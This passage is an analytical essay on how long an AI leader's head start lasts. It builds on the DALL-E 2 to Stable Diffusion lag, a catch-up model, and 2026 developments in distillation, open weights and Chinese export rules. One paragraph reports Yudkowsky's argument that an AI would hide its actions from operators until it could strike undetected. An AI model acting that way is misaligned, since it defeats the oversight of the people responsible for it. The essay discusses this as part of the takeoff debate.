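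On this reasoning, whether 138 days is a long lag depends on the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasted 30 days, the leader would finish 108 days before its nearest rival began. If it lasted ten years, the same lag would be less than 4% of the takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expect several powers to coexist in slow cases like that. They think commercial developers would probably license copies of their AI, and competitors would have time to develop comparable alternatives.

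Yudkowsky expects the fast case, and he thinks Christiano's profitable precursors may do very little. One of his examples is a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if each fission sets off 0.999 further fissions on average, but grows if each sets off 1.001. He points out that an hour before physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining reaction, their pile was almost critical. It contained nearly all of the final technology and produced nothing useful. In a technology of that kind, a rival one hour behind could have no power at all.

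Yudkowsky's other main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology", as he puts it, but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asks what the world would look like if each further improvement to brains had brought much smaller gains than the last. Other species should then have nearly caught up with humans, just as millions of species are poisonous and none has a monopoly on poison, but in fact one species dominates.

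Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and a trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve steadily. Yudkowsky answers that the example still proves something about intelligence, whatever evolution was selecting for, because a fairly small design change turned an ape's brain into one that could build spaceships. Both points seem right, which makes evolution a poor guide to how steadily engineers will progress but a decent guide to whether sharp thresholds exist.

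Yudkowsky also disputes the claim that no project could out-invent the rest of the world. Most people are not scientists, and scientists spend years at school, work part of the day, exchange ideas by slow speech and often repeat each other's work. Given these losses, he suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as humanity applies to a given scientific problem. This assumes an AI that uses its computing power far more efficiently than people use their brains.

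The image models of 2022 cannot settle this dispute. In OpenAI's own test, DALL-E 2 was no more photorealistic than GLIDE, so it crossed no obvious threshold. These models therefore don't show what happens to a rival that falls just short of one.

### How much capability fits into 138 days

If a technology's capability doubles every D days, a leader who is L days ahead is ahead in capability by a factor of

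$$2^{L/D}$$

The same lag of L = 138 days gives a factor of 1.59 if capability doubles every 207 days, 2.9 if it doubles every 89 days, and 24 if it doubles every 30 days.

This is only an illustration, because image quality has no scale on which it could double. Neither FID nor a win rate provides one, so "1.59 times as good" has no clear meaning for a picture. Language models can be measured on a scale that doubles. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the research organisation METR measured the length of tasks by the hours a skilled person would need, and found that the length AI completes half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Even then, an AI that can manage tasks 2.9 times as long is not necessarily 2.9 times as powerful, because the extra length may hardly matter for one job and be essential for another.

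Kokotajlo's post applies a similar idea to whole economies. He uses "soft takeoff" to mean roughly what he had heard Christiano predict, a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". At ten times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, 138 days would bring 3.8 years of industrial change, and at a hundred times they would bring 38. Many countries could have survived being four years behind in the nineteenth century, but a navy with the ships of 1862 would have stood little chance against one with the ships of 1900. So even in a soft takeoff with many close competitors, one of them could be overwhelmingly strong.

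The conclusion is still open to doubt. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later called one of the post's key arguments "importantly flawed", recommended leaving the post out of a review of the best work of 2019, and offered an improved version.

The comparison with navies also has a weakness, because it assumes that everything speeds up a hundredfold except catching up, which still takes 138 days. If copying sped up as much as inventing, the lag would shrink to about a day and a half, and the leader would be no further ahead in capability than before. The leader's gain from faster progress therefore also depends on how much the followers speed up.

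### A model in which followers catch up

Two economists, Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps, published a simple model of catching up in 1966. They wanted to explain how education helps people adopt new technology, such as a farmer who switches to a better crop, but the mathematics suits AI developers as well. Let T be the level of the best technology, which grows at a constant rate g, and let A be the follower's level. The follower closes the gap between them at a rate f:

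$$\frac{dT}{dt} = g\,T, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = f\,(T - A)$$

If the frontier stopped moving, a follower with f = 2 a year would halve the remaining gap every 4.2 months.

When the frontier keeps moving, the follower never reaches it. Divide the second equation by A, and the follower's growth rate is f times the proportional gap (T − A)/A. While the gap is small, the follower grows more slowly than the frontier and drops back, which widens the gap and speeds the follower up. The gap stops changing when both grow at the rate g, so that

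$$f\,\frac{T-A}{A} = g \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{T-A}{A} = \frac{g}{f}$$

The frontier is then 1 + g/f times as high as the follower. To get the lag, ask how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now. Going back a time τ divides the frontier by e^{gτ}, so e^{gτ} = 1 + g/f and

$$\tau = \frac{\ln(1 + g/f)}{g}$$

If f = 2 a year and g = 1, the frontier is 50% above the follower and the lag is ln(1.5) years, or 4.9 months. If g rises to 4, the frontier is 200% above the follower and the lag is ln(3)/4 years, or 3.3 months. Faster progress cuts the lag by a third but makes the gap four times as wide, so someone who tracked only the lag would think the followers were doing better.

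For a given catch-up rate f, the lag can never exceed 1/f, which is six months here. As the frontier's growth rate g rises, the lag shrinks toward zero while the gap grows without limit. We should therefore expect a short lag both when followers are quick and when the frontier is moving too fast for them.

The model also gives a fairer version of the earlier illustration. A lag of 138 days with a doubling time of 207 days implies f of about 2.08 a year. Keep that value and speed up the frontier:

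| Frontier doubles every | Leader's factor if the lag stays at 138 days | Lag in the catch-up model | Leader's factor in the catch-up model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.59 | 138 days | 1.59 |
| 89 days | 2.9 | 111 days | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 24 | 70 days | 5.1 |

At a doubling time of 30 days, the follower's extra speed reduces the lead from a factor of 24 to 5.1. That is still much larger than the factor of 1.59, even though the lag is half as long.

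A sudden gain behaves differently from a fast frontier. Write s for the follower's level as a share of the leader's, A/T. The two equations give

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = f - (f+g)\,s$$

so any departure from the usual share fades at the rate f + g. With f = 2 and g = 1, the follower's usual share is two-thirds. Suppose the leader makes a discovery that multiplies its level by ten overnight, which leaves it 15 times as high as the follower. After 138 days it is only 2.1 times as high. In this model a jump disappears within months, and only continued fast growth keeps a leader far ahead.

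That result is too optimistic about the followers. Right after the jump, the follower in the model doubles its level every nine days because it has so much to copy. Real groups have to understand what the leader did, find the people and buy the chips, and a bigger gap can make all of this harder. In other ways the model is too pessimistic, because followers can never overtake anyone or invent anything. Nelson and Phelps model only imitation, but much of what happened in 2022 was parallel work.

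### What a leader could do before rivals arrive

OpenAI did little during its 138-day lead that could have held anyone back. It did not sell access to DALL-E 2 for the first 105 days, and the model's ability to generate images could not stop Stability AI from finishing its own. To make a temporary lead last, a leader has to use it to gain something that outlives it, such as money, weapons or control over what rivals need.

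Much of that takes time, however clever the AI is. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that regulation slows things down, but disagree about how much. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines. People can already design one in a day and then have to wait for permission, so a program that designs one in an hour would save almost no time. He expects that a company close to building world-ending AI could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. Christiano thinks it unlikely that every country would hold back construction of factories, solar panels and robots.

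If Yudkowsky is right about permits, the owners of Christiano's half-price AI may never earn their six months of profits. They may also choose not to use it. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide 95% of its actions from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to get caught, while one that could hide everything would strike. Careful owners would also hold back, because revealing a half-finished advantage attracts unwelcome attention. In either case, the world would see few of the intermediate steps Christiano relies on, and the existence of precursors would not leave rivals better prepared.

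How rivals respond also matters. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of personal notes on the debate, attributes to Christiano the view that runners-up with almost equally capable AI could "fight back somewhat effectively" while they catch up. They could also pool their efforts, which would probably leave two or three coalitions of similar strength. But this depends on the runners-up being almost as capable. When a technology improves as slowly as image generators did in early 2022, a runner-up a few months behind meets that condition. With a doubling time of 30 days, it is still five times weaker even with its catch-up model.

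### When the leader's AI speeds up its own research

Nelson and Phelps assume that the frontier's growth rate, g, does not depend on how advanced the frontier is. That assumption fails if the leading AI does research on AI, because g then rises as the leader advances, so there is no longer a steady gap of g/f.

Yudkowsky made the classic case for this in 2008, in *hard takeoff*. He compares a bond that pays a fixed sum each year with one whose owner reinvests the payments. The first grows linearly, y = mt. The second follows dy/dt = my, so it grows exponentially, y = e^{mt}. When an AI improves its own ability to make improvements, he argues, the process should either peter out quickly or explode. Steady growth at a pace humans can follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he thinks unlikely.

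One commenter on the post objected that the equation doesn't show this, because m can take any value and no line separates slow growth from fast. That is true of the equation, but exponential growth is also the mild case. If dy/dt is proportional to y² instead, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and y reaches infinity in a finite time. Another commenter pointed out that people would do all the early work on such an AI, and that it would still rely on the human economy to build its parts, so progress should run at human speed for at least the first years.

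Christiano expects acceleration too, and disagrees mainly about where it starts. He imagines AI first making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again after perhaps another six months, then after three. He also talks of "doubling times" of 12, 6 and 3 months. Doublings of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on add up to 24 months in total, and after each one the remaining time has halved and the level has doubled. If R is the number of days left on this path, the level is proportional to 1/R, so a follower on the same path 138 days behind trails the leader by a factor of

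$$\frac{R + 138}{R} = 1 + \frac{138}{R}$$

When a doubling takes 12 months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.19. When it takes three months, the factor is 1.76. A week before the series would reach infinity, it is about 21. The lag stays the same throughout, and nobody makes a sudden jump. Any real process would hit some limit before infinity, but a large lead can appear well before the end.

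The effect of the speed-up on the gap depends largely on whether followers share in it. In the Nelson-Phelps formulas, if AI doubles both the frontier's growth and the followers' rate of catching up, the proportional gap stays the same and the lag halves. If the leader keeps its research AI to itself and only the frontier's growth doubles, the proportional gap doubles. Hardware could also slow everyone down, since experiments need chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether better software alone could sustain the loop of AI speeding up AI research on a fixed stock of computers. If it could, a shortage of chips would not hold the leader back.

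AI developers now report the beginnings of such a loop. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The effect so far is limited even on a generous reading. If the 26% were a share of working time, and that work now took no time at all while everything else stayed the same, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

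Outsiders have found less evidence that AI is speeding up research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (September 2026) interprets the scores on OpenAI's research tasks as flat. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI were already making research much faster, the index should have started to rise faster too, though with a delay, because months pass between a research result and the release of a model that uses it.

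## Which conditions of 2022 let others catch up, and do they still hold?

In the Nelson-Phelps model, the number f measures how quickly followers catch up. It was high for image models in 2022 because OpenAI and Google published their methods, a start-up could pay for the training run, the finished model fit on a gaming graphics card, and one company gave its weights away. By late 2026, most of these conditions had weakened for language models, though rivals had also found a faster way to learn from each other.

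### Published methods

Stable Diffusion's developers depended far more on what OpenAI had released in 2021, above all CLIP, than on DALL-E 2. They did not follow DALL-E 2's design and took little from its paper. To slow them down much, OpenAI would have had to withhold CLIP about a year before DALL-E 2 existed.

Leading developers disclose less today. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, scores 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. The average fell by 17 points in a year, to 41, partly because CRFM made several of the criteria stricter. But OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney scored zero for information about the model, which includes its size and architecture. In 2022, OpenAI's published paper on DALL-E 2 gave the number of weights in each part of the model. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is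 on the Decline*, Meta published no technical report on Llama 4, and Google was late with one on Gemini 2.5.

Open models partly make up for this because anyone who downloads one can inspect its architecture. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the training data and training code usually stay private. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 on Stanford's index despite releasing weights. Newcomers can therefore study a strong model's architecture but learn much less about how to train one.

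In his GPT-3 study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated in 2022 a 70% chance that the three leading language-model developers would publish less. He also estimated that if OpenAI had never published GPT-3 or the scaling research behind it, another developer would have made one of the two discoveries after about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Adding six months to a lag like Stable Diffusion's would more than double it.

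Employees also take ideas with them when they change companies. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work for OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell how much that has helped Tencent.

### Learning from a rival's outputs

A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion trained on Midjourney's pictures, was a modest early example of using another developer's model this way.

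Rivals now collect closed models' outputs on a much larger scale, if Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is right. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once.

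According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces step-by-step examples to train on. It also had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. MiniMax, the heaviest user with over 13 million exchanges, was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and it moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is right, a follower can start closing the gap the day after a release, without waiting for a paper.

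This account comes from the accuser, Anthropic, which sells Claude and uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic says that the rapid progress of such labs depends "in significant part" on American models, but it published no measurement of how much the copying improved their models. The exchange counts fit that claim better for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, which accounts for about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total.

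Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so it should shorten the lag behind models sold to the public much more than the lag behind models that developers keep private. In 2022 it would have been hard to use distillation to catch up with Imagen, because no outsider could prompt it.

### The cost of training

Cost mattered a lot in 2022 because one sponsor could pay the $600,000 for Stable Diffusion's final training run. An open image model can still be trained for a similar amount. *Z-Image* (2025) describes an open model with 6 billion weights from Alibaba's Tongyi laboratory, whose whole training process took 314,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, that is $0.6 million to $1.3 million. Other open image models have grown to between 20 and 80 billion weights, so Z-Image is at the cheap end.

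Language models are another matter. An A100 chip can perform at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, which puts a ceiling on Stable Diffusion's run:

$$150{,}000\ \text{hours} \times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds} \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{23}\ \text{operations}$$

ChinaTalk reports Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, more than 100 times as many. It also says China has less computing power than the United States. Even so, open Chinese models trail the best closed ones by months, so computing power can't be the only thing that determines the lag.

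A follower also pays less than the leader did. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $1.7 million for OPT-175B, Meta's imitation of GPT-3, and $12 million for GPT-3. Including trial and error, he estimates $6 million and $49 million. Two years after GPT-3, Meta had better chips, and other developers had published more software and know-how. Even if followers' budgets stay the same, a lead based on spending therefore shrinks, but slowly. If the cost of a run falls sevenfold in two years, it falls by only about 30% in 138 days.

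A larger computing budget can partly make up for less skill. Cottier estimates that with $2 million for computing, only the three to seven best laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3, because it would have required getting nearly everything right the first time. With $10 million, about four people with two years of experience between them could have done it. He is 85% confident that no university, very small company or volunteer group publicly produced a comparable model on its own in the two years after GPT-3.

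In 2022 the blogger Rickard concluded from Stable Diffusion that "the cost moat is nearly gone". He was largely right about image models. Stable Diffusion was built by a university group, volunteers and one generous start-up, and a coalition like that would now struggle to compete in language models. Large companies have taken its place. Alibaba, for example, plans 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Open language models can still follow closed ones quickly, but that depends on what a handful of firms decide.

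### Running the model

Stable Diffusion's low memory requirement did not help Stability AI catch up with DALL-E 2, but it later let thousands of people improve the model at home. One of their versions matched DALL-E 2 on aesthetics, which the original had not.

The strongest open language models are far too big for that. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the open version of Meta's Muse Spark has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Using only some of the weights for each step saves computation, but a machine still needs room for all of them. Even at half a byte per weight, they need 408 gigabytes, about 60 times what Stable Diffusion needed. Muse Spark can just about run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. A model with 2 trillion weights, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, needs at least a terabyte.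 Image models can still be small, and a fast version of Z-Image runs in under 16 gigabytes.

People who can't own the hardware can rent it. In 2022 Cottier estimated that running the open model BLOOM on rented machines for a day would produce 150 million English words for $240, compared with $4,000 for the same amount from GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. He estimated that the largest worthwhile deployment would cost about a fifth as much as developing the model. A model's size therefore keeps out hobbyists, and with them much of the free improvement that Stable Diffusion received, but it does little to stop criminals. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

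### Willingness to release

Google had a better model than Stable Diffusion, Imagen, in May 2022 but did not release it, so the ability to match the leader was clearly not enough. Stability AI was willing to release its models, and DeepFloyd, which built the open counterpart to Imagen, was affiliated with it. Without Stability AI, open models might have taken far longer to catch up.

More companies release strong open models today, but several keep their best one back.

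| Developer | Model | Weights public | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Yes | Larger firms need a separate agreement to sell access |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | No | No performance figures published |
| Mistral | Large 4 | Yes | |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Yes | Released after a security review |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | No | Access through Alibaba's apps and API |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview | No | Selected organisations only |

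Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, as Axios (April 2026) reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, and released the open version 190 days later, on 15 October. By then it had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Under the open licence, a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue has to sign a separate agreement before it sells access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, whereas DeepSeek allows this freely.

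Alibaba had published the weights of earlier flagship Qwen models but withheld those of Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November 2026. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports Alibaba's own figures, which Stan had not verified. They show the model narrowly beating Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, 75.7 to 74.2, and losing to it on another, 48.5 to 59.6. By these figures, Qwen4-Max was close to the frontier in at least one skill, but people could not download it. Alibaba has promised open versions of smaller models in the series.

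ChinaTalk describes openness as a strategy for fast followers, who give up revenue in exchange for users, trust and a reputation. By this reasoning, a company has less reason to release its weights as it catches up with the leaders. Qwen4-Max fits the pattern, but one model is weak evidence, and Alibaba may have had other reasons, possibly including a proposed law.

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of the most advanced models. The rule would apply to a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten. No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, but four had reached the second, by Epoch AI's count. Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion weights, would also exceed the second. An open model that equalled the best closed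 ones would almost certainly rank in the top ten, so the third criterion could apply to the very models that close the gap.

The proposal exempts technology that is already public, and "automatic authorization" may be available for open-source technology, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to release large models before the rule takes effect, so the proposal could shorten the lag for a while. The rule was still a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared, but exporters of the listed technologies already had to register.

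Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the releases but isn't doing so now. Two months before the proposal, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against relying on President Xi Jinping's praise for open source, because Xi called for "security and controllability" in the same speech. The main danger for the lag is that one government could hold back several of the best open developers at once. A single developer's refusal to release its models would not have that effect as long as others kept releasing theirs. Stable Diffusion's developers worked in several countries, none of which required a licence to export model weights in 2022.

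The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties, which makes releasing weights a little easier, but the exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk.

Developers can also deliberately release a weaker model. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. Alibaba dropped training data that would improve attack skills. The measured lag in hacking may therefore grow even if these companies could close it. This partly resembles the control OpenAI wanted in 2022, when it filtered DALL-E 2's training pictures, but now the followers apply some of it themselves.

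### Leads that outsiders can't see

All these lags run from the day a model becomes known. Suppose the leader finishes its model on day c and announces it on day a, and a follower finishes an equal one on day o and releases it on day r. The leader's real head start is

$$o - c = (r - a) + (a - c) - (r - o)$$

The actual lag between two models is the public lag plus the time the leader kept its model secret, minus the time the follower did. For DALL-E 2, this adjustment to the public lag was a few months at most.

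The gap could be much larger for a developer that decides not to sell its best model. Anthropic still had not put Mythos Preview on general release in November 2026, about seven months after it showed unusually large gains in hacking. Selected organisations use it for defensive security work. Anthropic sells other strong models, so its customers are not seven months behind in everything. But rivals cannot easily distil a model they cannot buy, and they have less of it to copy.

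Imagen was an easier case than Muse Wonder, because Google published a paper with scores, and DeepFloyd could work from the design. Meta has published no performance figures for Muse Wonder, so nobody outside can say which open model will one day equal it, or what date to measure the lag from. Anthropic at least told outsiders that Mythos Preview existed. If a developer announces nothing, tables of lags leave out its lead.

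Secrecy on the follower's side has the opposite effect. DeepMind published Gopher, which beat GPT-3, 19 months after GPT-3's publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 about four months earlier and DeepMind could have published Gopher about nine months earlier, which would have cut the gap to about 14 months. He thinks both delays came partly from a wish to postpone wide access to a powerful model, and that both probably slowed imitators. If every leading laboratory keeps its best work secret, the public record can overstate a lead as easily as understate it.

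### Ideas, scale and private data

A lead that comes from an idea should fade faster than one that comes from scale, because rivals can copy an idea without buying more computing power. The 2022 case supports this. GLIDE improved on the first DALL-E mostly through its method, and the Munich group published a related method the same month. GPT-3 improved on earlier models mostly through scale, and its lead over open models lasted far longer.

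However, scale holds back some rivals much more than others. DeepMind beat GPT-3 within seven months. By Cottier's account, it had lacked only the insight that such a model would be so useful, so GPT-3's advantage over DeepMind was an idea, which spread once OpenAI had demonstrated it. A lead based on expensive scale may therefore last much longer against most competitors than against the richest ones. A lead based on an idea can also last if its owner keeps the idea secret, but the 2022 case can't show how long, because most of what Stable Diffusion's developers needed was public.

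The 2022 case is also a poor guide to catching up when the leading model takes far more computing power to train. DALL-E 2 had only about five times as many weights as Stable Diffusion, and a single sponsor could afford the computing power needed to close the gap. If an advance came from a training run of 10²⁶ operations, most of the 2022 participants could not match it, however much of the research they had read.

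The role of private data is harder to judge. Rickard expected image models to "probably converge in quality" because none of their developers had proprietary data. They did converge in general appeal, but DALL-E 2 stayed ahead at following prompts for more than 15 months. Its training images, which OpenAI never released, may be one reason, but so may its prior, its larger decoder or later changes to the service. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that training data is now among the subjects companies are least open about, so a rival that falls behind because of data may not learn that data was the cause.
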